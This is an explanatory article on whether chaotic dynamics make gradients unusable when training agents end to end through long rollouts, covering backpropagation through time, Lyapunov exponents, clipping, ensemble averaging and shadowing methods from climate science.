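# Whether chaotic dynamics limit end-to-end optimization through long agent rollouts

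## Training a system through its own rollouts, and the argument from chaos

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts on its surroundings repeatedly, basing each action on what has happened so far. It may steer a drone, or be a language model that types commands into a computer. Engineers can train an agent by letting it run from start to finish, scoring the result, and adjusting the program so that later runs score better. This is usually called end-to-end optimization, because the training target is the outcome of the whole run and nobody specifies what the separate parts should look like.

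Agent rollouts now often last hundreds of steps, sometimes thousands. Many processes of that length are chaotic, meaning roughly that a tiny early difference grows exponentially until it changes everything that follows, as in the weather. Several researchers have concluded that chaos limits what end-to-end optimization can achieve. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the training works, which this section explains first.

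### States, policies and returns

For an agent such as a walking robot, the *state* at a given step is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and an *action* is what the agent does at that step. *PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018), a study of robot learning, gives the robot's position and velocity as an example of a state and its motor torques as an example of an action. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as θ. Many policies involve chance. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines a policy as a map from each state to probabilities over actions, from which the agent draws one.

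A *rollout* (often called a "trajectory" in robotics) is one complete run from the first state to the last, and the number of steps in it, T, is the *horizon*. The agent collects a reward at each step, and the *return* is the sum of these rewards. Because chance affects each rollout, training aims to maximize the *expected return*, which is the average return over all the randomness.

Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and a large one gives the future more weight. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 percent, so the end of a very long rollout can have almost no effect on the total.

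The last term is the *gradient*, a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the objective changes as that parameter changes. A training program estimates the gradient, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. This works only if that direction keeps improving the objective over the distance moved.

### One form for many systems

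Robots are one case of something more general. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, write any process that proceeds by repeated steps as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ),

with a loss to minimize that adds up over the steps:

l(θ) = l₀(s(0), θ) + l₁(s(1), θ) + l₂(s(2), θ) + …

The function f maps one state to the next. For an agent, f combines the policy's choice of action with the environment's response. The loss is the negative of the return, and any random draws enter f as extra inputs. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) points out that this form also covers tasks where only the final result counts.

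Metz and colleagues list three examples in a table: the successive layers of an ordinary neural network, an agent learning from rewards, and a learned optimizer. A learned optimizer is a trainable program that replaces the hand-written rule engineers usually use to adjust a network's parameters. A similar table by Vicol and colleagues includes recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. Diffusion models, the common kind of image generator, are another example. They start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained one using the score of the finished picture in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

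| System | State s | One application of f | Parameters θ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Hidden state | Reading the next item | Weights of the network | Prediction error at each item |
| Robot control | Condition of robot and surroundings | One action and the response to it | Parameters of the policy | Reward, with sign reversed |
| Learned optimizer | Parameters of the network in training | One update of that network | Parameters of the optimizer | Error of the network after a number of updates |
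| Image generator | Partly cleaned image | One removal of noise | Weights of the generator | Score of the finished image, with sign reversed |

Evidence about chaos in training comes from many different areas of research because the systems share this form. An experiment on learned optimizers can be relevant to robots if the two step functions behave alike, which needs to be checked in each case.

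### Backpropagation through time

Improving θ requires the derivative of the loss, which is harder to compute over repeated steps because the same parameters act at every step and each of their effects spreads through all later steps. Werbos's 1990 paper *Backpropagation Through Time* illustrates the difference between a direct and a total effect with two equations, z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 directly raises z₃ by 3. It also raises z₂ by 4, which adds another 20 to z₃, so the total effect is 23. Backpropagation computes such total effects exactly, for every parameter, in a single pass through the calculation. Backpropagation through time applies the same method to a system that evolves step by step.

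A simple example is a three-step rollout in which the state s(t) is a drone's distance from its course. The error doubles at each step and the policy adds a constant push θ, so s(t+1) = 2s(t) + θ. If the drone starts on course, at s(0) = 0, and θ = 1, the next three states are 1, 3 and 7. The outcome of interest is the last state, s(3).

The calculation works backwards from the last step. The third step adds θ directly to the outcome, which contributes 1 to the derivative. The third step also doubles any change in s(2), so the push in the second step contributes 2. The push in the first step is doubled twice, so it contributes 4. The derivative is the sum, 7. As a check, raising θ from 1 to 1.1 moves the drone's final position from 7 to 7.7.

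The earliest push contributes most because its effect has the most steps to double. In a 30-step version, the first push alone would contribute 2²⁹, or about 537 million. When the state has many components, the factor of 2 becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, and the gradient contains long products of these matrices.

The calculation runs backwards because the weight of each step depends on the weights of the steps after it. One sweep from the end therefore computes them all. Werbos notes that a forward calculation is also possible but takes far more computation for large networks. For the backward sweep, the computer must store the intermediate results of the whole run, and every step must be a known function that is continuous and differentiable.

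Werbos described control as one use of the method. The designer connects the policy to a model of the system it controls and to a measure of performance, then propagates the derivatives of total performance back through all three. Early applications included optimizing a robot arm's energy use and the gas industry's profits. Roboticists still use this approach. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) describes a drone that learns to avoid collisions in a differentiable simulator, meaning one whose every step has a derivative. Training differentiates the discounted return with respect to the policy's parameters.

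### Two ways for an outcome to reach the parameters

People say that a training signal "passes through" a rollout in two situations that have little in common mathematically.

The drone above is an instance of training by *pathwise gradient*. Derivatives travel from the outcome back through every step, the response of the surroundings included. The alternative is a *score-function gradient*, which involves no derivative of the surroundings. The agent draws its actions at random from its policy, the rollout ends, and somebody or something scores it. The training program then works out, for each action drawn, which change of θ would have made that action more probable, and multiplies this by the score:

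gradient estimate = return × (sum over steps of the gradient of log π(action | state)),

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action. In practice one first subtracts a typical return, so that choices from better-than-usual rollouts become more likely and choices from worse ones less likely.

Suppose a drone clips a branch at step 200. A pathwise gradient gives the amount by which a slightly different motor command at each earlier step would have shifted the collision. With a score-function gradient, the training program has only the bad score, so it makes all 200 commands somewhat less likely, including the good ones. It has to compare many rollouts to work out which commands contributed to the collision, a problem called *credit assignment*.

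The pathwise estimate needs derivatives through the whole rollout. The score-function estimate needs only the sampled scores and remains valid when the environment responds in jumps, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows in a framework that covers both methods.

Some systems can be trained with either kind of gradient. Clark and colleagues trained an image generator by carrying the derivative of an image's score back through all 50 steps of noise removal, which they compare to backpropagation through time in a recurrent network. Other researchers had already trained the same kind of generator by treating each step of noise removal as a decision and weighting the decisions by the final score. So we cannot tell which kind of gradient trains a process just from knowing that it is long and iterative.

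With language-model agents there is usually no such choice, because a computer's command line has no derivative. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a real Linux terminal, with more than 300 turns in the longest rollouts. When a rollout ends, a test program runs checks on the result, and the score depends on how many pass. The score is assigned to the last token (tokens are the word fragments in which such models write), and a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the score, is used to distribute credit over the earlier steps. The loss covers only the tokens that the model produced. The terminal's output serves as context, and no derivative is taken through the terminal.

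Other methods use no critic and assign credit more crudely. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), training methods that rely only on the final outcome typically credit all the actions in a rollout equally, so they may reinforce actions that contributed nothing.

Both kinds of training count as end-to-end, since both use the outcome of a whole rollout to adjust the parameters. If derivatives explode along the chain of steps, this directly harms the pathwise gradient, which consists of those derivatives. The explosion may also harm the score-function gradient, but showing that would require a separate argument.

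### The argument from chaos

Researchers have mostly stated the case in pieces, in papers on robots, learned optimizers and learning theory. Put together, it has four premises.

1. Small changes in an agent's parameters grow exponentially over a long rollout.
2. The derivative of the outcome therefore becomes too large and too erratic to guide learning.
3. Every other way to get a gradient drops distant effects, changes the objective or costs too much.
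4. The agents that matter have such dynamics, and their developers train them through those dynamics.

*Conclusion:* end-to-end training can reliably shape only behaviours whose effects do not hang on fine detail over long stretches.

Premise 1 applies the ordinary meaning of chaos to an agent. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) opens with two states that differ by the smallest amount a computer's number format can register. In a chaotic system, even a difference that small can lead to vastly different futures, and the return over a long horizon becomes highly sensitive to the initial state. A change in θ disturbs the state at every step, and each disturbance can grow in the same way.

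The standard reference for premise 2 is Parmas and colleagues, who named the problem "the curse of chaos". Their attempts to optimize by differentiating through simulated rollouts failed because the gradients were huge and their direction was essentially random. Scaling the gradients down would not have corrected their direction, and by the authors' account even millions of rollouts would not have averaged the noise away. Metz and colleagues add that the derivatives in such cases are formally correct but of little use for optimization. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) reports the same problem in models that learn to predict a system's motion. It finds, in a simple linear setting with unstable dynamics, that gradients away from the best solution become exponentially uninformative as the horizon grows.

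Premise 3 is there to close the exits. Vicol and colleagues compare the main ones:

- Full backpropagation needs a forward and a backward pass through all T steps for each update.
- Truncated backpropagation covers only K steps at a time, which is cheaper and tamer, but the gradient is then biased because it leaves out longer-range effects.
- Evolution strategies perturb the parameters at random and compare the results. They need many complete runs per update, and what they follow is the gradient of a smoothed objective, an average over nearby parameter settings.

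Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, estimates that when noise dominates the measurements, the number random search needs for a gradient grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that would be on the order of 10¹⁸ measurements, which Yom calls "unpayable".

Premise 4 contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that the dynamics of important agents are chaotic in the relevant way. The second is that training goes "through" those dynamics in a sense that makes the chaos matter. Nobody disputes that the rollouts are long. The terminal agent has 300 turns, and *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) reports that a single rollout of a web research agent often takes hundreds of searches. But a long process isn't necessarily chaotic, and the length of a rollout doesn't determine which kind of gradient is used in training.

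The conclusion is about reliability, and much training can still succeed. Slowing down near obstacles helps a drone almost regardless of the exact gust or angle of approach, so on this argument training can instil the habit. Training would find a manoeuvre only by luck if the benefit came 1,000 steps later and depended on every intermediate state being exactly right.

Yom goes further, arguing that gradient descent is unfit to produce systems that learn, because learning takes place over long timespans and gradients become unstable over long timespans. Yom puts the time limit at roughly the inverse of the fastest rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and infers partly from practice that it is soon reached. Researchers typically cut off the gradients of recurrent networks after fewer than 100 steps, and Yom doubts that deep thought fits into so few. But Yom grants that simulation can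 still reveal the probabilities of outcomes beyond that limit. This bears directly on premise 2, because an expected return is an average weighted by those probabilities.

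## Chaos and exploding gradients

Premises 1 and 2 concern exponential growth in the state and the gradient, respectively. The Lyapunov exponent governs both.

### The Lyapunov exponent

When two rollouts follow the same rule from starting states a tiny distance d apart, the gap between them changes by an average factor of e^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. After T steps, the gap is about d·e^(λT), as long as it stays small. Nearby rollouts separate exponentially if λ is positive and converge if it is negative.

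When the state has many components, a small difference can grow in some directions and shrink in others, so the system has one exponent per dimension. The largest soon dominates, and people usually mean that one when they speak of "the" Lyapunov exponent. Its exact definition uses the Jacobians. Let J(t) be the matrix of derivatives of s(t) with respect to s(t−1). Multiplying the Jacobians of all T steps gives the effect of a small change in the starting state on the final one, and

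λ = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) · ln ‖J(T) J(T−1) … J(1)‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

The standard example is the logistic map, a simple population model with the rule x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t)). With r = 4, a value that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, and the Jacobian is the single number 4(1 − 2x). The first four steps from x = 0.2 are as follows.

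| Step | x before the step | Size of 4(1 − 2x) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 1.12 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 0.922 | 3.37 | 9.07 |
| 4 | 0.289 | 1.69 | 15.3 |

The individual factors vary widely, but their product is close to 2⁴ = 16. This is because writing x as sin²(πy/2) turns the logistic map into the "tent map", which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it back onto itself. Each step exactly doubles a small difference in y, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Converting back to x changes the product only by a factor that depends on the first and last values, so it does not build up over time.

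After 30 steps, the typical sensitivity is therefore about 2³⁰, or 10⁹, so someone who knows the starting value to nine decimal places knows almost nothing about the value of x by then.

### What counts as chaos

Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, note that mathematicians still have no generally accepted definition of chaos. Under the usual working definition, a chaotic system follows a fixed rule without randomness, stays within a bounded region, never settles into a repeating pattern, and has a positive Lyapunov exponent. The logistic map at r = 4 meets all four conditions from almost every starting value.

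Boundedness has a large effect on training because a system whose nearby states keep separating within a bounded range has to fold as well as stretch. The logistic map's value after 30 steps, plotted against the starting value, rises and falls between 0 and 1 in 2²⁹ (about 537 million) humps. The slope is enormous almost everywhere and changes sign at the top and bottom of every hump. A gradient taken at a point on this curve therefore gives the right direction over only about a billionth of the range.

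An exploding gradient can still be informative. The drone from the previous section, whose error doubles at each step, also has an exponent of ln 2, but its error grows without bound and never folds back. Its final position is linear in the push θ, with slope 2^T − 1. This gradient is also huge, but its sign is always right, and dividing it by a suitable constant would make it usable.

A harder case is an unstable system that stays bounded. The logistic map stays at x = 0.75 forever if it starts exactly there, yet its slope at that point is −2 and its exponent is again ln 2. Hunt and Ott cite such repelling fixed points as a reason not to define chaos by a positive exponent alone. A robot balancing upright is near a point of this kind. If its policy corrects every small lean, the robot and policy together have a negative exponent.

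Random noise also drives rollouts apart, so a fair test for chaos compares two nearby rollouts that receive the same random draws. In Hunt and Ott's example, a point at angle θ on a circle moves at each step by K·sin θ plus a random angle drawn uniformly from the whole circle. Its next position is unpredictable for any K. But a small gap between two points that receive the same random angles changes by a factor of |1 + K·cos θ| per step. The average logarithm of this factor is about −0.07 for K = 0.5, so the points drift together, and about +0.41 for K = 3, so they separate. (Hunt and Ott's own measure of chaos, which also counts exceptional trajectories, is zero up to K = 1 and positive above it in their simulations.) A pathwise gradient is likewise computed with the random draws held fixed, so noise alone does not make it explode.

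In robotics, contact is the most important effect that can be mistaken for chaos. When a ball reaches the top edge of a wall, a tiny difference in height decides whether it bounces back or goes over. The outcome is extremely sensitive there, but only for throws that reach the edge, and the whole difference arises in one step. For all other throws the derivative is modest, so the gradient does not reflect the jump. Pinball is less clear-cut, because every collision with a round bumper also magnifies small differences in angle, and a long series of such collisions is chaotic. Metz and colleagues give rigid-body simulation with contacts as an example of a chaotic system, and they describe a common remedy for the jumps, smoothing the contact force over a short distance. Smoothing makes the derivative exist everywhere, but it does not necessarily remove the exponential growth.

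### The gradient as a sum of products

The drone's three-step calculation has a general form. Let G(t) be the derivative of s(t) with respect to θ, and B(t) the direct part of it, from step t alone. The Jacobian carries the earlier effects forward, so

G(t) = B(t) + J(t) G(t−1).

Substituting the same formula for G(t−1), then for G(t−2) and so on, gives

G(t) = B(t) + J(t) B(t−1) + J(t) J(t−1) B(t−2) + … + J(t) … J(2) B(1).

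For the drone, J = 2 and B = 1, so after three steps the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, as before. The gradient of the loss is the sum over all steps of G(t) times the derivative of that step's loss with respect to the state. If the loss also depends on θ directly, each step adds one more term, which contains no product of Jacobians.

An action taken n steps before the loss thus contributes to the gradient through a product of n Jacobians. The same kind of product defines λ, so the contribution grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λn). A factor of 1.1 per step becomes almost 14,000 after 100 steps, and the earliest actions dominate the gradient. A factor of 0.9 leaves less than 0.003 percent, so early actions have almost no effect on the gradient. Early and late actions contribute on a similar scale only if λ is close to zero.

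People often judge a system by the eigenvalues of its Jacobian, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. This works when every step has the same Jacobian, but it can mislead when the Jacobians vary, and then only their product over the whole rollout is reliable. Suppose one kind of step takes the state (x, y) to (0, 2x) and another takes it to (2y, 0). Both Jacobians have only zero eigenvalues, and repeating either step twice reduces any state to zero. But if the two steps alternate, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), and continues to quadruple every two steps.

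Researchers first encountered these problems in recurrent networks. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described both exploding and vanishing gradients in 1994. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio extended their analysis in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), showing that in a standard network, gradient contributions from distant time steps must vanish if the recurrent weights are small enough. If the weights are above a certain threshold, gradients can explode but don't always do so.

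Pascanu and colleagues also described a way for gradients to explode without chaos. A network can have several resting states, each with its own basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting states that lead to it. If a tiny change in a parameter puts the state on the other side of a boundary between basins, the network ends up at a different resting state. In a long rollout, the loss then has a nearly vertical wall at that parameter value. They plotted such a wall for a single-unit network run for 50 steps. They mentioned that a network might also be chaotic but did not examine that case in depth.

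### A theorem for chaotic networks

A decade later, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz proved a general result in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*. A chaotic attractor is a bounded set of states that attracts nearby trajectories and on which the motion is chaotic. If a recurrent network has one, then for almost every starting state in the attractor's basin, the product of Jacobians between distant steps grows exponentially, and the gradient of the loss diverges as T goes to infinity. The result covers standard RNNs, piecewise-linear RNNs, and gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs.

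Most of the proof follows from the definitions. Chaos requires λ > 0, which makes the products of Jacobians in the gradient grow without limit. Oseledets's theorem guarantees that almost all trajectories in the basin share the same λ.

The result also requires that the parameter directly affect the state at some step. For networks whose units have a kink in their response, Mikhaeil and colleagues also assume that the attractor never touches a kink exactly. Their proof shows that one term of the sum grows, but it doesn't rule out that other terms cancel it. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely, so this hardly matters in practice, but "must diverge" is slightly stronger than what the written proof establishes.

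The paper also proves that gradients stay bounded at a stable fixed point or on a stable repeating cycle. In quasi-periodic motion, which combines oscillations with no common period, the product of Jacobians can grow or shrink, but not exponentially.

The theorem concerns infinitely long rollouts, so it doesn't give a horizon at which training should fail. That horizon depends on λT, the exponent multiplied by the length of the rollout. In one of the paper's test cases, the Lorenz system (a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere), λ is 1.5 per unit of time and each simulation step covers 0.01 units. A small difference therefore doubles about every 46 steps, and over 1,000 steps it grows by a factor of roughly 3 million. In the logistic map, a difference grows by about that much in 22 steps. Knowing that a rollout lasts "thousands of steps" is therefore of little use without knowing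 how long a difference takes to double.

The theorem is a problem for scientists who want a network to imitate a chaotic system. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) explains that a network must itself be chaotic to reproduce chaos, so successful training leads to diverging gradients. Designs that prevent exploding gradients can also prevent the network from learning chaotic dynamics. For instance, Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that a network cannot be chaotic if its recurrent weights are restricted to preserving lengths.

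Agents are in a better position, I would not say a safe one.

A drone's policy can fly well without reproducing the turbulence around it. The drone hardly influences the gusts, so changing θ barely affects them, and their chaos need not enter the gradient. The growth that matters is in the part of the state that the policy can affect, such as the drone's position and speed, where a good policy damps errors.

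### Experiments on optimizers, a robot and a box of discs

Even a very small system can show the problem. In a blog post, *Exploring hyperparameter meta-loss landscapes with Jax*, Luke Metz ran 50 steps of an ordinary optimizer on a curve with one variable and two valleys. He then plotted the average loss over the run against the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves at each step. Nothing in the procedure was random, but the plot looked noisy because slightly different learning rates sent the optimizer along quite different paths.

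Metz and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger systems. One was the Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator Brax, with a small neural network as its policy. They fixed all the random draws, moved the policy's parameters along a randomly chosen line, and plotted the loss at each point. The curve was smooth with only a few simulation steps and became increasingly jagged as they added more.

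They also computed the gradient repeatedly with different random draws, at several points along the line, and found that its variance grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. Yet for rollouts of eight steps, they showed that the loss looked smooth when averaged over the draws.

Their second system was a learned optimizer that trained a small network to recognize handwritten MNIST digits. They used the same batch of images at every step, which again removed all randomness. Longer training runs produced a mixture of smooth and jagged stretches in the loss. The variance of the gradient grew only modestly at some settings of the optimizer's parameters and exploded at others. They acknowledge that many random directions gave flat, well-behaved curves, and that they chose one starting point and direction out of ten candidates to make the instability visible. The experiment therefore shows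 that unstable regions exist, but not how common they are.

The third experiment modeled a material made of discs of two sizes, packed tightly into a box. An optimizer started from a random arrangement and shifted the discs for up to 256 steps to lower the energy of the packing. Metz and colleagues differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller discs. The variance of this derivative grew quickly with the number of steps, especially for the smallest diameters. Earlier researchers had successfully tuned the diameter by the same method, but they had started close to a stable packing, where the discs settle into the same final arrangement after a small disturbance.

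Metz and colleagues call the random-start case chaotic. Under the strict definition it probably isn't, because the discs come to rest, and a system at rest in a stable arrangement has no positive Lyapunov exponent. Which arrangement they reach is still sensitive to small changes, so this case looks more like the basin boundaries of Pascanu and colleagues, with a great many basins close together. The distinction may not matter much to someone following the gradient over a few hundred steps, but it does mean that a process can eventually settle down and still give useless gradients before it does.

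In the most direct test of the mechanism, Metz and colleagues again used the Ant. They compared a policy with an ordinary random initialization to one with the same initialization but every parameter multiplied by 0.01. For each, they recorded the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at individual steps, the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product of Jacobians, and the size of the gradient.

| Policy | Eigenvalues at single steps | Accumulated product | Gradient |
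|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary initialization | Many larger than 1 | Grows exponentially | Explodes |
| Same parameters × 0.01 | Many close to 1 | Little or no growth | Stays under control |

The body, the ground and the simulator were identical in both cases, so the difference in policy determined whether the gradient exploded. This is good evidence that the product of Jacobians is the cause, but weaker evidence that stable gradients are easy to get. The factor of 0.01 was chosen because it prevented the explosion, and a policy that small barely responds to the robot's state. The robot hardly moves its legs, so its stability isn't useful. Comparing two policies that both walk would have been more informative.

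### Clipping the gradient

Pascanu and colleagues proposed gradient clipping, which would be an easy solution if the gradient's size were the only problem. Whenever the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, the training program scales the gradient down to that threshold without changing its direction.

"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" motivates gradient clipping by picturing the loss as a wide, smooth valley with a single steep wall. The gradient at the wall is very large, so an ordinary step would throw the parameters far across the valley. A clipped step moves them only a short way, back onto smooth ground where normal training can resume. On real data from Nottingham, a music dataset on which networks learn to predict the next notes, clipping reduced the test error from 3.80 to 3.48.

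Clipping needs smooth ground beside the wall, and a chaotic rollout doesn't have it. In the 30-step logistic map, there is another wall a billionth of the range away. Clipping also doesn't fix the main problem, which is the relative sizes of the contributions to the gradient. Suppose that the recent actions contribute a vector of length 1 that points in a useful direction, while one early action contributes a vector of length 10⁹ whose direction is valid only over a tiny distance. After the gradient is clipped to length 1, the early action still determines almost the whole step, and the useful part has shrunk to a billionth of its original length.

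If the program averages gradients over a batch of rollouts before clipping, the rollout with the largest gradient dominates the average and sets its direction. Clipping each rollout's gradient separately prevents this, but the average then no longer estimates the true gradient, and near-random directions mostly cancel.

Metz and colleagues tested clipping on the Ant with a range of learning rates and clipping strengths, but no combination gave positive performance. They published no curves from this sweep, so readers cannot tell whether any setting came close. The result is consistent with their other Ant experiments. Training on the full gradient through 400 steps also failed, despite an extensive search over settings, and backpropagation produced a walking robot only when they cut off the gradient after far fewer steps.

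Two other experiments gave similar results. In the one-variable example from Metz's blog post, training diverged quickly without clipping. With clipping, it settled in one of the loss's many small local minima, and the result was decent from a lucky starting point but much worse from an unstable one. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained networks to imitate the Lorenz system, scaling every gradient to length 1. These networks reproduced the system much less well than networks whose state was periodically reset to match the data during training. LSTMs had the same problem, even though their gates are meant to protect gradients over many time steps.

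### Averaging over more rollouts

Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise without biasing the gradient. The average of N independent estimates has 1/N the variance of a single estimate, so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls only by a factor of √N.

Averaging over more rollouts is impractical when the noise grows exponentially. If the typical size of the noise grows as e^(λT), its variance grows as e^(2λT), and the number of rollouts N has to grow just as fast to keep the error constant. With the exponent of the logistic map, each additional step requires four times as many rollouts, so doubling the computing budget would add only half a step. At 30 steps, bringing the error down to about 1 would take 2⁶⁰ rollouts, or roughly 10¹⁸.

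By the same formula, the number of rollouts needed grows much more slowly when λ is small. If a difference takes 46 steps to double, as in the Lorenz simulation, the number of rollouts quadruples every 46 steps. Extending the horizon from 50 steps to 100 then takes about 4.5 times as many rollouts, which is often practical, but extending it to 1,000 steps is not practical.

### How far premises 1 and 2 hold

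Premise 1 is correct for rollouts with a positive Lyapunov exponent in the part of the state that the policy influences, but it is false as a general claim about long rollouts. The Ant with the shrunken policy is a counterexample, and so is any network that settles into a stable cycle. Determining whether a particular agent fits the premise requires measurement, and the answer can change during training because the policy is part of the dynamics.

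Premise 2 is well supported for pathwise gradients in chaotic systems. In both theory and experiment, these gradients grow exponentially, and folding makes their direction useless as well as their size. The drone shows that growth alone would not be enough to make them useless. None of these experiments shows that the *expected* return is jagged, and the averaged curves were smooth in the Ant and the disc packing. So the evidence so far counts against computing the gradient pathwise, but leaves open whether a usable gradient exists.

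Even the systems that failed are not chaotic everywhere. Metz and colleagues note that a simulated robot is stable in regions without contacts, and that an optimizer is stable if its learning rate is extremely small. They add that these regions are often not the interesting ones and that optimization generally moves towards instability. This drift towards instability is plausible for a learned optimizer, since larger steps train a network faster until they become unstable, but less so for a robot that has to keep its balance, since a better policy is usually also more stable.

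## Whether the expected return stays smooth when single rollouts do not

The jagged curves in the previous section mostly show the returns of single rollouts with their random draws held fixed. The expected return can have a gentle slope even where the return of every rollout it averages over has a steep one.

In the 30-step logistic map, for example, if the starting value is uncertain by a millionth of the range, the outcome is averaged over several hundred of the map's humps. Their upward and downward slopes cancel, so the average stays very close to 0.5 wherever the rollout starts. This average is smooth but flat, so a training program could not use it to choose between starting values. A usable gradient needs an average that is smooth and still depends on the parameter.

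### Weather and climate

Climate scientists have studied this problem for decades. Annan and Connolley (*Chaos and Climate*, 2005) explain that chaos greatly affects weather forecasting but seems to matter much less for climate prediction. A weather forecast follows one trajectory of the atmosphere, while a climate prediction concerns long-run averages.

Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, tested the idea on the Lorenz system. They varied r, a parameter representing the temperature difference that drives convection, and recorded the average of a variable related to heat flow. They also computed the exact derivative of that average with respect to r, using the same backward method used to train neural networks.

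| Length of run | Average plotted against r | Exact derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (part of one loop around the attractor) | Smooth, but rises too slowly | Steady, but too small |
| 0.44 (one loop) | Smooth, with about the right trend | Roughly right, with errors of up to about 100 percent |
| 2.26 (several loops) | Right trend, with isolated bumps | As large as 10⁴ in either direction |
| 131.36 (about 100 loops) | Nearly a straight line with slope 0.96 | Around 10¹⁰⁰ |

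In the longest runs, the plotted average is almost straight, but its exact derivative is extremely large. Chaos puts bumps on the curve that become lower and much narrower as the run gets longer. Their height falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the run's length, while the derivative grows exponentially, at a rate that matched the Lyapunov exponent. A derivative of 10⁵⁰ can describe the curve only over intervals of about 10⁻⁵⁰, far finer than a computer's usual number format can resolve.

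Lea and colleagues suspected that the average over an infinitely long run has no derivative. Their results don't establish this, because functions can become infinitely steep and still converge to a smooth limit. For example, the maximum slope of sin(n²x)/n grows without bound as n increases, but the function converges to zero everywhere.

Running the system at two clearly different values of r and comparing the averages is a more reliable way to measure the trend. The same approach worked in a larger model, according to *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model*. Direct comparisons converged to a stable answer whether or not the ocean was chaotic, while derivatives did so only without chaos. But direct comparison needs a separate run for every parameter, which is practical for a few climate parameters but not for every weight of a large neural network.

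### Getting a gradient from a chaotic system

Two methods recover the slope of a long-run average for many parameters at once. One, the ensemble-adjoint method, averages the derivatives of many short runs. Lea and colleagues cut their longest run into 299 segments of length 0.44, differentiated each one and averaged the results. This took the same amount of computation as before, but the result was now within roughly 10 percent of the true slope over much of the range.

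The segments must have the right length. For r below 40, the estimate was too low because the segments ended before the system had fully responded to the change. Segments of length 0.66 reduced this error but gave more scattered estimates, and segments of length 0.1 gave estimates that were too low at every r. Lea and colleagues point to a similar error in an earlier climate study, which differentiated through ten simulated days and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the air near the surface by 0.12 K, while models that include the slow warming of the sea gave 1.5 to 4.5 K. A system with several chaotic processes on different timescales may have no suitable segment length.

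The other method is shadowing. An ordinary derivative compares two runs that start from the same state with slightly different parameter values, and chaos drives them apart. But the starting state has no effect on a long-run average if the system eventually shows the same statistics from any start. *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (Wang, Hu and Blonigan, 2012) therefore lets the second run start from any state. The method finds the trajectory at the changed parameter value that stays closest to the original throughout, and lets that trajectory speed up or slow down a little to stay aligned with the original. The gap between the two stays small, so the derivative stays moderate however long the run is.

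The shadowing lemma guarantees that such a companion trajectory exists if the system is uniformly hyperbolic, meaning roughly that its stretching and shrinking directions are clearly separated everywhere. For hyperbolic systems, *Convergence of the least squares shadowing method* (2013) proves that the computed slope approaches the true one. In the Lorenz experiments, the method gave consistent slopes from runs of length 50, and the random error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the run length. The method also did better than direct comparison at values of r for which the system is not hyperbolic.

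Few agents meet the assumptions behind shadowing, which requires the objective to be an average over unlimited time and the system to forget its initial state. A robot that walks steadily comes close to meeting them. A drone that hits a tree does not resume flying, and the score for a finished task depends on a single ending, so neither case has the stable statistics that shadowing needs.

### Long-run averages that are rough

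Some chaotic systems settle into stable long-run statistics at each parameter value, but those statistics change erratically as the parameter varies. Physicists say that a system has *linear response* if its long-run averages have a derivative with respect to the parameter (*On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems*, 2018). The logistic map is the standard example of a system without linear response. *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (2016) traces the failure to the top of the map's curve, at x = ½, where the slope is zero. Trajectories that pass near this point bunch together, which creates sharp spikes in the long-run distribution. Changing the parameter moves the spikes, which makes the average change jaggedly.

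The Lorenz system's average probably jumps near r = 24.74, where lasting chaos begins, and above r = 90, where the system switches in and out of repeating cycles.

According to *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems* (2019), an average over many chaotic logistic maps can respond smoothly even though no single map does, provided that the maps' parameters differ and are smoothly distributed. If the distribution isn't smooth, the average doesn't respond smoothly even with infinitely many maps.

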